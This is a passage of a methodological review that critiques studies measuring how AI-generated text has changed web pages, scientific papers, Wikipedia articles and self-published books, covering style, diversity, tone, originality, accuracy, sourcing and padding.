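According to their methods section, Dolezal and colleagues measured style by comparing the three-character sequences in pairs of pages. In lower case, with spaces counted as characters, "the cat sat" contains nine such sequences, from "the" to "sat". The phrase "the cat ran" also contains nine, and the two phrases share six. The Jaccard index is the number of shared sequences divided by the number that appear in at least one of the texts, which here is 6/12, or 0.5.

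For "the cat sat" and "the sun set", the index is only 2/16, or about 0.13. All three sentences have the same plain style, with an article, a noun and a past-tense verb. The index differs only because two of them are about a cat.

Short character sequences carry information about style. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) cites a comparison in which sequences of two and three characters were among the most accurate ways to identify an author. But they also pick up many other things. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey of such methods, lists spelling, tense, emoticons, and word stems such as "bio" that reveal the topic. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) gives the example of "f th", which occurs in "of the" and "if the" but also in "grief therapy".

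Authorship researchers usually count how often each character sequence occurs. The Jaccard index ignores frequency, so it treats a page that uses "ing" once the same as a page that uses it forty times. Since nearly every page contains the most common sequences, much of the measured difference between two pages probably comes from their subject vocabulary.

Length also affects the index. Suppose two unrelated short texts each contain a random 30% of the sequences common in English. They share 9% of those sequences and together contain 51%, so the index is 9/51, or 0.18. If both texts are longer and contain 50% each, the index rises to 25/75, or 0.33, with no change in style. The team limited this problem by using only the first 2,000 characters of each text, but shorter texts can still differ in length, and a 100-word paragraph has only about 600 characters.

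The style embeddings mentioned in the results section would be a much better signal. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, trained such embeddings by teaching an encoder to predict whether the same person wrote two texts. An encoder can often do this by detecting a person's favourite topic, so the researchers used texts from the same conversation to make topic less useful. The resulting embeddings separated style from content better than embeddings trained without that control.

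The team probably used character sequences to measure style, since the methods section gives details about them. If so, the lack of a significant link between style and the AI share is weak evidence, because such a crude measure could easily miss a real change in voice. The results section also compares AI and human pages on meaning and tone, but not on style. A style comparison would have been a more sensitive test than a correlation across 33 months.

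### Whether writers differ less in complexity

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, took a different approach and measured how much texts differ in complexity. For each text they calculated five numbers:

- the share of its words that are distinct
- how many words occur only once
- the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same
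- how unpredictable the choice of words is
- the average distance between grammatically linked words

They then calculated each number's variance (the average squared distance from the mean) across all texts from the same month, and averaged the five variances. Suppose distinct words make up 40%, 60% and 80% of three texts, and a model's edits change those shares to 55%, 60% and 65%. The mean is still 60%, but the variance falls by 94%.

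The team applied this to 318,490 stories from a Reddit creative writing forum, 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers on the preprint site arXiv, and 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of American local news sites. All three series begin in January 2018. The Patch series ends in November 2023 and the other two end in November 2024.

| Texts | Variance before ChatGPT | Immediate change at its release | Variance afterwards | Did past AI use help predict variance? |
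|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Falling | None detected | Falling nearly three times as fast | Yes (p = 0.036) |
| Reddit | No clear trend | None detected | Falling | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Patch | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Falling (p = 0.049 for the change in trend) | No (p = 0.114) |

The timing only partly supports AI as the cause. The arXiv abstracts had been growing more alike for years before ChatGPT, so something else must have started that decline in variety. The sharp drop at Patch is hard to attribute to AI because few contributors could have adopted ChatGPT as soon as it came out. The Reddit data fit best, with no clear trend before the release and a gradual decline after it.

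The last column comes from a Granger test, which checks whether a forecast of one series from its own past values improves when the past values of another series are added. A significant result means that earlier AI use helped predict later variance. It doesn't show that AI caused the change, since a third factor could have affected AI use first and variance later.

For Reddit, the forecast used the previous 20 months of both series, so the model estimated 41 numbers from only 62 months of data, and its result could easily be a coincidence. Sourati and colleagues suggest that the long lag reflects slower adoption of AI on Reddit, but the model included every month from one to 20 back, so its result isn't specific to a 20-month delay. ChatGPT was available for only the last 24 of the 83 months, so most of the "AI use" in the earlier data must have been detector errors. The Patch test had even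 less data, so its result is not good evidence that local news escaped the effect.

Text length could also distort the results, because writers reuse more words as a text gets longer, which lowers the share of distinct words. If stories became more similar in length, this share would vary less between them even if nobody's style changed. The study describes no correction for this.

The team's rewriting experiment is more convincing because it kept the authors and subjects the same. The team took 1,000 texts from Reddit and 1,000 from arXiv, all from before ChatGPT, and asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro to rewrite them, using ordinary requests such as "Rephrase the following text". In the main results, variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, source and request, and ten of those falls were significant. The team reports significant reductions of 21% to 50%, but the smallest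 in the main results works out at 18%. The exception was Llama 3 correcting the grammar of arXiv abstracts, where variance rose by 23%.

The rewriting largely preserved meaning. In 87% of cases, the cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite was above 0.95. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs by hand and rated their similarity of content 2.97 out of 3 on average.

Rewriting also made writers' traits harder to predict. The team trained classifiers to guess traits such as age, personality and political party from people's writing, then tested them on rewritten versions. The score for guessing the age group of members of Congress from their speeches fell from 0.35 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.24. Scores for the other traits stayed further above chance. The classifiers had learned only from unedited text, so unfamiliar wording may explain some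 of the drop.

These results apply to texts that a model has rewritten in full, and the effect on a pool of rewritten and untouched pages would be smaller. If models rewrote 35% of pages and cut the variance among them by 30%, the variance of the whole pool would fall by about 10%. If the rewritten pages also became more complex on average, the difference between them and the untouched pages would add variance and offset part of that fall.

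### Forty-four years of conference papers

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* reports much less evidence of narrowing. It covers the full text of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. The 2024 conference was the first for which authors could have used ChatGPT, because they submitted their papers in September 2023.

In the study, researchers measured how many words a text runs, on average, before its vocabulary starts to repeat. They used only the first 1,500 words of each paper so that length would not affect the result. This number rose by 18.9% between 2021–23 and 2024–26, while sentence lengths remained as irregular as before.

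The researchers conclude that their results contradict Sourati and colleagues' claim, but the CHI figure describes variety within each paper, while Sourati and colleagues measured differences between texts. If every author adopts the same rich vocabulary, each paper becomes more varied but the papers become more alike. Sourati and colleagues found something like this in their own data, where average complexity rose while the variance fell.

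Counting the phrases that papers share is a better test of uniformity at CHI. The researchers repeatedly drew 25 papers from each year, kept the first 2,000 words of each, and calculated the share of distinct four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers. This share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% in the decade or so before 2021, then rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025. This increase of about a tenth began three years before any author could have used ChatGPT. In 2026, when AI use was probably highest, the share fell back to 0.39%.

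Two mistakes nearly produced a false trend. The researchers first kept the total number of words constant, so the sample shrank from 31 short papers in early years to nine long ones in recent years. With fewer papers, a phrase is less likely to appear in more than one, so phrase sharing appeared to decline. The second mistake involved the publisher's copyright notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 papers sampled for 2020 but in only 6% of all papers from 2019. Cookie notices and site templates could distort a study of web pages in the same way.

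CHI papers changed in style but hardly became more alike. Given one paper from 2021–23 and one from 2024–26, a classifier that used only words such as "of", "across" and "while" could tell which was later about 86% of the time, compared with 58% for a similar split at 2014. These words carry almost no information about a paper's subject, so counting them is a promising alternative to counting three-character sequences in studies of web pages. The change in style could still have causes other than AI, because the conference grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026 and many of the authors must have been new.

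### Dashes and stock words

Researchers can also count how often the known habits of AI prose appear. At CHI, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23. The researchers suspect that newer models stopped using the most notorious words, so a fall in "delve" doesn't mean people have stopped using AI.

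Bestvater and colleagues counted four such habits on web pages. The table shows uses per 10,000 words and the change to early 2026 from two starting points.

| Habit | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2026 | Change since first half of 2023 | Change since second half of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.79 | 4.20 | 11.19 | +93% | +166% |
| Commas before the last item in a list | 34.04 | 42.57 | 55.51 | +63% | +30% |
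| Stock AI words | 11.94 | 21.42 | 26.02 | +118% | +21% |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.87 | 1.88 | 2.36 | +171% | +26% |

Comparing 2026 with early 2023 makes all four increases look dramatic. But according to Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked*, the counts cover only pages published after 30 November 2022. Most pages carry no date, and few of the dated pages in early 2023 could have been that new, so the first figures come from a small sample. If the comparison starts six months later, only the increase in em dashes still looks dramatic.

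The list of 27 stock words and phrases also includes common ones such as "key", "essential" and "significant", so a change in subject matter could affect their combined frequency. That frequency was 25.66 in early 2024 and has hardly changed since, while the share of .com pages with signs of AI writing has more than doubled. This is consistent with models having stopped using some of these words.

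The average use of a stylistic habit can rise while pages become less alike. If 100 pages each have five em dashes per 10,000 words and ten of those pages change to 65, the average rises to 11, close to the real increase, but the pages differ more from each other than before. Researchers testing for a uniform voice should therefore report how widely each habit varies between pages as well as its average.

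### Scoring tone

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text as positive, neutral or negative. Dolezal and colleagues used one trained on 124 million tweets. It gives each label a probability and picks the highest, so a page with probabilities of 45% for positive, 40% for neutral and 15% for negative counts as positive. AI-generated and AI-assisted pages scored 0.70, and the rest scored 0.34. Dolezal and colleagues call these figures sentiment scores in their results section but define the signal in their methods section as the share of pages labelled positive, so the figures could be either shares or average probabilities.

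Each page has its own tone score, so the average should change in proportion to the AI share. If human pages still averaged 0.34, an AI share of 35% would raise the overall average to 0.47. That is a much bigger change than AI pages could make to the average similarity between pairs of pages. The monthly average for tone did rise with the AI share.

The exact size of the gap is doubtful for two reasons. In a tweet, "amazing" and "love" usually mean someone is pleased, but a kitchen company may use the same words to sell kitchens. The classifier also received only the first 500 characters of each text, or about 80 words, and the opening of a page may be more upbeat than the rest.

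The kind of page may also affect the gap in tone. In He and Govindan's sample, 80% of mostly AI-written sites had a clear financial incentive, compared with 60% of other sites. If 80% of pages on money-making sites and 20% of pages elsewhere were positive, regardless of who wrote them, that difference in mix would produce a gap of 12 percentage points. Even if all pages on money-making sites were positive and no others were, the gap would be 20 points, well short of the 36 that Dolezal and colleagues found. Finer differences between kinds of page could explain more of the gap, but AI text is probably more cheerful than human text.

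To find out by how much, researchers could have people rate the tone of several hundred complete pages, choose a classifier that agrees with their ratings, and use it to compare AI and human pages of the same type. The other half of the complaint, that the writing is "sanitised", would need a different measure, because a product review can be neutral in tone and still leave out every fault. For reviews, a better measure might be the share that mention a drawback.

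### Originality as distance from earlier text

Pages can differ from one another without being original. If ten cooks each copy a different old recipe, their pages are as diverse as the originals, but they add nothing new. Researchers measure originality by comparing each new text with texts published before it.

Researchers who measure originality by checking whether new texts resemble earlier ones have to keep the number of earlier texts fixed. Suppose any earlier paper has a 1 in 10,000 chance of resembling a new one by coincidence. The chance of at least one match is 26% with 3,000 earlier papers and 45% with 6,000. New papers would seem less original simply because the literature had grown.

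Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, avoided this problem in a study of more than 26,000 scientific papers from 2015 to 2025. In each of eight fields, they compared 300 papers from each year with 3,000 from the previous five years. They divided the papers into 160-word passages, which also prevents the length artefact that Liu and Shu found in similarity measures. Two passages matched if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.84 and they shared at least six fairly distinctive words. They excluded pairs that had an author or a run of five words in common, so the matches are closer to paraphrase than to copying.

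Matching passages made up an average of 0.43% of a paper's text in 2015–2020 and 1.34% in 2025. These figures are low partly because 3,000 papers are a small sample of any field, so the tripling matters more than the level. The increase came mainly from a rise in the share of papers containing a match, which reached a quarter by 2025. Only about 5% of the matched pairs were linked by a detected citation. In a second database covering three fields, matched text rose from 1.56% to 2.97%.

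When the researchers had AI models summarise pairs of similar passages and compare the summaries, only 614 of 9,943 pairs made essentially the same point. But the annual number of such matching pairs was 3.6 times as high in 2021–2025 as in 2015–2020, so the increase in similarity wasn't limited to phrasing.

The best-fitting starting point for the trend was 2021, the same year shared phrasing began to rise at CHI. That was before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have started the trend if ChatGPT is what brought AI into scientific writing. The yearly averages fit a flat line followed by a steady rise from 2021, with a correlation of 0.99, which makes a large acceleration after ChatGPT's release unlikely. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider AI a plausible contributor but say that their study doesn't establish the main cause. They suggest that scientific language may have been converging already.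 The papers came from ranked search results rather than a random sample, so changes in the database could also have contributed, although the increase remained after checks on paper length, publisher and search rank.

A fixed pool covers a smaller share of the literature each year, so it may miss a growing number of real matches. When the researchers instead compared papers in one area of computer science with all the earlier papers available, matched text rose from about 0.12% to 0.34%, a similar proportional increase.

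*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) accounts for growth in a different way, by comparing each article with the ten most similar articles from the previous two years and then rescaling the scores within each year. Researchers can use these scores to test whether one group of authors has become more original relative to another, but not whether originality overall has risen or fallen.

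### What a web version would need

Nobody appears to have built an equivalent measure for ordinary web pages. The closest work tracks how much text reappears between crawls. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compares two collections of South Slavic web pages gathered about two years apart. On average, 82% of the texts in the newer collection had no near-copy in the older one. This figure may overstate originality, because the method looks for overlapping four-word sequences and would count a thorough paraphrase of an old page as new. It would also count an old page as new if the first crawl had missed it.

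*RefinedGAW* (2026) covers German academic websites over a longer period. The share of collected web page text that had not appeared in any earlier crawl fell from 92.4% in February 2013 to 40.5% in June 2025. The comparison counts only exact copies as repeats, and the pool of earlier crawls kept growing, so pages that stayed online would lower the share every year.

A proper web measure would need new pages with reliable dates and a fixed number of older pages on the same subjects. Researchers could choose a few hundred subjects in advance and collect the same number of old and new pages on each every year. A random pool wouldn't work, because 3,000 pages drawn from billions would almost never include two on a subject as narrow as descaling a kettle. Researchers would also have to remove templates and legal notices, and decide whether to count product descriptions that shops copy from manufacturers.

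Researchers could test an originality measure before using it. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) proposes adding material to the pool of comparison documents and checking that a text's originality score falls. The score should fall when the pool gains an exact copy or a paraphrase of the text, and keep falling as more of the text's individual claims appear in other documents. The paraphrase test matters most for AI-written content because a model can reword an old page in seconds.

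Two comparison pools would be better than one. A pool that always covers the previous five years will contain more and more AI pages, and new AI pages may match those rather than older human writing. A second pool of only pre-ChatGPT pages would show how much new pages repeat what people had already written. Matches with that pool should become rarer as subjects change, so researchers would do best to compare the match rates of AI and human pages on the same subject from the same year.

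## Measuring accuracy, sourcing and padding

A page can be original and still be wrong or useless. Quality can mean that a page is true, easy to check, free of filler, useful or original. Dolezal and colleagues used the share of claims that human checkers refute, the number of links, and how far a text can be compressed as signals of the first three. One measure of originality works on scientific papers but not yet on web pages. Researchers have no signal for the usefulness of web pages, although sales and ratings give a rough idea of how useful books are.

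None of the three signals changed significantly with the AI share. The accuracy result is very weak evidence because the test would probably have missed even a doubling of the error rate. The clearest evidence of unreliable AI text comes from Wikipedia, where reviewers checked the sources cited in AI-written articles and often couldn't find the articles' information in them.

### How the fact-checking worked

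Dolezal and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to extract up to five factual claims, such as statistics and dates, from up to 6,000 characters of each page. They instructed it to skip opinions, predictions and vague statements. They then recruited 50 people through Prolific and gave each of them the claims from five pages to check. The checkers looked for evidence from established sources, such as major news organisations, governments and universities, and rated each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". The error rate for each month is the share of that month's claims that the checkers refuted.

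Checkers spent an average of 41 minutes on the task, or about 100 seconds per claim if each of the five pages had five claims. In that time, a checker can confirm when a company was founded, but often can't trace a statistic to its origin. A fifth of the assignments overlapped so that the team could calculate how often checkers agreed, but the paper doesn't give the result.

Agreement between checkers matters because their mistakes can hide a real difference, just as detectors' mistakes can. Suppose 5% of claims on human pages and 10% on AI pages are false, and checkers mark 60% of false claims and 3% of true ones as false. They would mark 5.9% of claims on human pages and 8.7% on AI pages as false, so the measured gap would be less than three percentage points, when the true gap is five.

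### Why the test was too small

Fifty checkers with five pages each make 250 assignments, covering about 200 different pages because some went to more than one checker. Over 33 months, that averages about six pages and at most 30 claims a month.

Even with perfect checkers, 30 claims a month are far too few. If 5% of claims on human pages and 10% on AI pages are false, an AI share of 35% raises the overall error rate from 5% to 0.65 × 5% + 0.35 × 10% = 6.75%, a change of 1.75 percentage points. The standard error of a monthly figure, which is the typical size of its random error, is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 30), or about 4 points, more than twice that change. In a month with no AI text, checkers would usually find between zero and three false claims, an error rate of 0% to 10%.

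If the AI share rose steadily from 0% to 35% over the 33 months, the expected correlation would be only about 0.12, and it would have to reach 0.34 to be significant. A study of this size would therefore miss a doubling of the error rate about nine times in ten. The real chance of missing it is higher, because carelessly written pages tend to contain several errors, so five claims from one page provide less information than five claims from five pages.

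Comparing AI pages directly with human pages would be far more efficient than comparing months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, a researcher needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent claims from each group. For 5% and 10%, that is 431. If claims from the same page have a correlation of 0.2 (an assumed value) and each page supplies five, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 780 claims from 155 pages. The table applies the same factor to three designs.

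| What the study compares | Error rates, human and AI pages | Claims needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 33 monthly averages with the AI share | 5% and 10% | About 35,000 |
| AI pages with human pages | 5% and 10% | About 1,550 |
| AI pages with human pages | 1% and 2% | About 8,300 |

The team's checkers worked for about 34 hours in total. At the same pace, the direct comparison of 5% with 10% would take 43 hours. The human pages would have to match the AI pages in subject and type of site, and the checkers shouldn't know which were which. The study would need about three times as many claims if its checkers were as error-prone as those in the earlier example.

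### Claims that nobody can check

The real error rates may be closer to 1% than to 10%, with most of the uncertainty coming from claims that checkers can neither confirm nor refute. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. A second model, GPT-4.1 nano, took up to ten claims from each article in a random sample of 1,000 and compared them with Wikipedia. For the 567 subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided.

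The collection was built by following links from an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, so its subjects became more obscure with each step. The share of claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted rose from 14% two steps from the start to 43% six steps away, while the share it contradicted stayed at about 1%.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model can supply many facts that Wikipedia leaves out. A search of selected websites partly supports this, confirming 57.6% of the claims about subjects with no Wikipedia article. But invented details about an obscure subject will also rarely contradict a source, because few sources mention the subject. The error rate in the random sample would be 1.2% if all the undecided claims were true, but nearly 9% if a quarter of them were false.

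The model that judged the claims also makes mistakes. A human reviewer checked 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind, and counted 24 refuted claims where the model had counted 33.

Dolezal and colleagues' checkers could choose "not enough evidence" as a verdict. Those claims count towards the total but not as errors, so if AI pages contain more such claims, they will look more accurate than they are. Reporting the share of each verdict separately for AI and human pages would show whether this is happening.

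True but trivial claims distort the error rate too. If a page makes four claims about boilers and one is false, its error rate is 25%. Adding six true statements such as "boilers need regular servicing" would lower the rate to 10% without correcting anything. To allow for this, researchers could test usefulness directly. They could give people a practical question and either an AI-written or a human-written page on the subject, then measure how many answer correctly and how long they take.

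### Counting links

To test whether pages are giving fewer sources, Dolezal and colleagues stripped out menus, headers, footers and sidebars, counted the remaining links, and divided that count by the number of words. They call these outbound links, but the method they describe would also count links to other pages on the same site. It also counts all links equally, so a "buy now" button counts as much as a reference to a medical journal.

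Short pages with many links can also sharply raise the monthly average. Suppose a sample has nine 1,000-word articles with ten links each and one 60-word shop page with 12 links. The shop page has 200 links per 1,000 words, which brings the average to 29. If a second such page replaces one of the articles, the average rises to 48, even though sourcing in the remaining articles is unchanged. The median (the middle value) is 10 in both cases.

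Some links are a sign of low quality. The 32 near-identical AI-written sites found by He and Govindan existed to link to paying customers, so they would score well on a count of links. A better count would include only links to other sites and leave out advertisements, shops and social media buttons. Even then, the linked source may not contain what the page says.

### Whether the sources support the text

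Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, many of them students, published *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* in January 2026. The organisation ran 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022 through the detector Pangram, which flagged 178. About half of its staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles.

Invented sources, the expected problem, appeared in only 7% of the flagged articles. More than two-thirds failed verification because they cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information. Counting links or footnotes would not have detected this.

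The review didn't include a comparison group, and many human-written articles might also fail such a test. If 2% of cited sentences on Wikipedia lack support in their source, an article with 40 cited sentences has a 55% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence. But in most of the flagged articles nearly every cited sentence failed, which an ordinary rate of human error can't explain. Checking about 30 unflagged articles the same way would have been enough to confirm a large difference, even if a third of them had failed.

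Newer models still make unsupported claims. These are still the main concern in Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update six months later. English Wikipedia banned text from chatbots in March 2026, with exceptions for translation and minor copyediting.

Studies that only count references give less consistent results. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) looked at articles created in August 2024. The 207 English articles that at least one of two detectors flagged had 0.67 footnotes per sentence, compared with 0.97 for all new English articles, and about a fifth as many links for their length. The footnote gap was smaller in French and German, and flagged Italian articles had slightly more footnotes than average.

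Each detector wrongly flagged about 1% of older articles, so up to 58 of the 207 flagged English articles may have been human-written. The true gap is therefore probably larger than measured. The type of author could explain part of the gap. Of the 45 English articles that both detectors flagged, Brooks and colleagues found that eight promoted a business or other organisation and eight pushed a particular viewpoint, and people wrote both kinds of article long before ChatGPT.

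### An encyclopedia written by AI

Researchers can compare Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, with Wikipedia on the same subjects. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) matched 1,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts, using versions from September 2026.

| Average per article | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
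|---|---|---|
| Words | 10,201 | 11,785 |
| Citations | 337 | 258 |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |

Academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's, while Grokipedia cited posts, blogs and other user-generated content nearly five times as often as Wikipedia did. Mehdizadeh and colleagues didn't check whether the sources supported the text, and a think-tank report can be more accurate than a newspaper article. They also studied heavily edited articles, where Wikipedia is at its best, so the gap could be smaller for obscure subjects.

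An analysis of Grokipedia at its launch, *What did Elon change?* (2025), found that it cited more sources than Wikipedia, not fewer. The two studies used different samples, and Grokipedia had changed between them, so the number of citations can change within a year. A larger number also doesn't guarantee better sources. In the launch version, 5.5% of articles cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, about nine times the proportion on Wikipedia.

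Saeed and Razniewski used Wikipedia to fact-check claims from 1,000 Grokipedia articles about heavily edited subjects. They found 1.8% of the claims false and 19.1% undecided. Articles that GPT-5 mini wrote from memory on the same subjects did better, at 0.8% and 13.3%. But the Grokipedia articles were more than three times as long, so checking ten claims per article covered much less of each one. The study also compares two AI encyclopedias and treats Wikipedia as correct, so it can't show whether Wikipedia is more accurate than either.

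### Using compression to find padding

Gzip, the program behind the padding signal, stores repeated passages only once. The phrase "clean the filter. " has 18 characters, counting the final space, so three copies take 54. A simplified program could store the phrase once and add a three-character instruction to repeat it twice, for a total of 21. Dividing the original size by the compressed size gives a ratio of 54 / 21, or about 2.6. A 54-character text with no repetition would not shrink, so its ratio would be 1.

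If Dolezal and colleagues instead used the inverted formula from their methods section, padded texts scored lower and they tested for a correlation in the wrong direction. That would hardly affect their conclusion, because the correlation they found was almost exactly zero.

Text length also affects the compression ratio. Gzip adds at least 18 bytes to every file, and a plain English character takes up one byte. If Gzip halves the size of the text itself, 100 characters become 50 + 18 = 68 bytes, a ratio of 1.47, while 10,000 characters give a ratio of 1.99. Longer texts also contain more earlier passages for Gzip to refer back to. A trend towards longer pages could therefore look like a trend towards padding, unless researchers compress samples of equal length.

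Compression also fails to detect the kind of filler people complain about most. "Choosing the right kettle can make a real difference to your mornings" repeats almost nothing, so it compresses no better than a sentence full of facts. A table of train times compresses very well because its layout repeats, even though every line is useful. The lack of a correlation is therefore weak evidence that AI text isn't padded.

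Counting distinct, specific facts per 100 words would better measure the padding people complain about. A model could extract the facts, and people could check a sample of its work. Length is easy to measure separately, and more AI writing doesn't always make pages longer. On an employee benefits site that He and Govindan describe, posts became more formulaic after the site apparently switched to AI, but their median length fell from 474 words to 373.

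### Trying to measure slop

People often call low-quality AI text "slop", a word that covers nearly all of these faults at once. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define it. The team grouped the answers into seven kinds of fault:

- too little information for the length
- irrelevance
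- factual errors
- bias
- repetitive or formulaic structure
- incoherence
- unsuitable tone, including wordiness and unnatural language

Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search questions. People wrote some of the articles and models wrote others. The editors first said whether each text was slop, then marked the faulty passages.

The editors labelled about a third of the texts as slop, but rarely the same ones. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs of editors was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, close to the 0 expected by chance. They agreed much more on where the problems were, with 64% to 80% of marked passages overlapping with another editor's. Texts with more marked passages were more likely to be labelled slop. The editors' idea of slop depended on what the text was for. Irrelevance was the strongest predictor of the label overall, but factual errors and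 poor structure mattered most in the short answers.

Models did even worse at recognising slop. With the same instructions as the editors, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini found only 8% to 12% of the texts that the editors had called slop. GPT-5 scored higher when the team asked about one fault at a time, but those scores don't show that it could tell which articles had faults. It marked at least one passage in 80% of the news articles, compared with the editors' 82%, and the team reports a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.83. A program that marked 80% of the articles at random would score about 0.82 and 0.80.

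Automatic text measures were only slightly better than guessing. The best set, based on sentence structure, ranked a slop text above a non-slop text 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better, but for now a "slop rate" in a web study would mostly reflect one person's or one program's taste. Rating the seven faults separately is more promising, since the editors agreed better on some of them, especially factual errors and bias.

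### Self-published books

Unlike most web pages, books have a public record of what readers chose. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026. They matched each e-book with its Amazon sales up to 90 days after release. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

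| AI text detected | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of the best-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 73% |
| Up to a quarter of the book | 17.1% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than a quarter | 20.0% | 12.1% | 10% |

Books that were more than a quarter AI-written sold, on average, about half as many copies as books with no AI text. Readers may have liked the books with more AI text less, but covers, advertising and the author's reputation also affect sales.

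Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that books with AI text have fewer readers than books without it mostly because of differences between their authors. Authors who use AI would mostly have attracted fewer readers anyway, so the gap in readership greatly overstates how much worse AI makes a given author's book.

The average book got worse by the available measures. Reimers and Waldfogel report that sales ranks, the number of ratings and average star ratings all declined as AI spread. According to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary of their work by the National Bureau of Economic Research, monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025. With so many more releases, more books also found a modest readership. The researchers estimate that readers gained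 slightly overall, which is possible despite lower average quality if readers can avoid the bad books.

Human authors may still lose income. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per book fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres, even among books with no AI text. They also found that best-sellers with substantial AI text used more rare phrases from existing books than other best-sellers did. They counted a phrase as rare if it appeared in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge collection of web text. This suggests that some of the more distinctive language in successful AI books isn't original.

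### Translations, news and advice

The evidence on machine-translated pages is mostly anecdotal. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes a dispute over OKA, a translation project whose translators use chatbots. Wikipedia's editors let OKA continue, but they will block any translator who receives four warnings within six months for content that fails verification and then offends again. The rule shows that editors considered the errors a problem, but not whether such errors are more common than in human translations.

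Translations also complicate comparisons that rely on detectors to identify AI text. Brooks and colleagues found that Binoculars flagged 57 articles by one prolific Italian Wikipedia contributor as AI-written. The contributor had translated them from French. If human authors wrote the originals carefully, such pages could make AI text look more accurate than it is when a model writes from scratch. A fact-checking study should put translations in a separate group.

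Direct comparisons are much rarer for news, health advice and product pages, where errors can cost readers money or harm them. The indirect evidence concerns how much care publishers take. He and Govindan found a site whose car-maintenance guides all began with a stray piece of computer code that a chatbot had almost certainly produced. Anyone who read the pages before publication would have noticed it.

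Sites with mostly AI-written text also do less to win returning readers. Of these sites, 3.1% had subscription or donation links, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and the gap appeared in every category of site. A publisher who earns money from single visits has less reason to avoid disappointing readers. These differences are consistent with lower quality but don't measure it, since a plumber's website can be accurate without a subscription link.

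### Comparing AI pages with the older web

Spam and careless writing filled much of the web long before 2022, so the quality of AI pages should be compared with a baseline from that time. Data from He and Govindan allow a rough comparison. They selected pages for their detector with a filter that rejects heavily repetitive text and pages with little continuous prose. Among English pages with enough text, 79% from October 2014 passed, compared with 85% of those from 2020 to 2026.

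The same data show more repetition within sites. Of the pages that passed the filter, 17% of the older group and 24% of the newer group shared more than half their content with other pages on the same site. The newer group includes many human pages, and changes in web design could affect both figures, so AI may have had little to do with either trend. The filter also can't detect false statements. At most, the comparison suggests that the older web wasn't consistently well written.

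The right human baseline also depends on which pages AI replaces. Suppose 5% of claims are false on the average human page, 10% on AI pages, and 12% in articles that a content farm buys from hurried freelancers. If the content farm switches to AI, its error rate falls from 12% to 10%, even though AI pages have twice the error rate of the average human page. If a specialist magazine with a 2% error rate switches, its error rate rises to 10%.

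A study could fact-check pages from the Internet Archive to measure how accuracy differs between 2019 and 2026, and how it changes when a site starts using AI. Checkers would receive pages from both years in random order, with dates and site names removed where possible, and judge whether each claim was true when the page appeared. The sample should include the same sites before and after they began using AI, and similar sites that never did.

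## Correlating the signals with the AI share over time

To find out whether the web changes as AI text spreads, researchers can sample new pages every month, compute a signal and the AI share for each sample, and correlate the two series. Dolezal and colleagues did this for all six fears and found significant correlations for two, similarity of meaning and cheerful tone. Both are weaker evidence than such low p-values would normally be, because the AI share rose through most of the period and anything else that rose over the same three years would have correlated with it. The four nonsignificant results are also weak evidence, because 33 months are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

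### The six results

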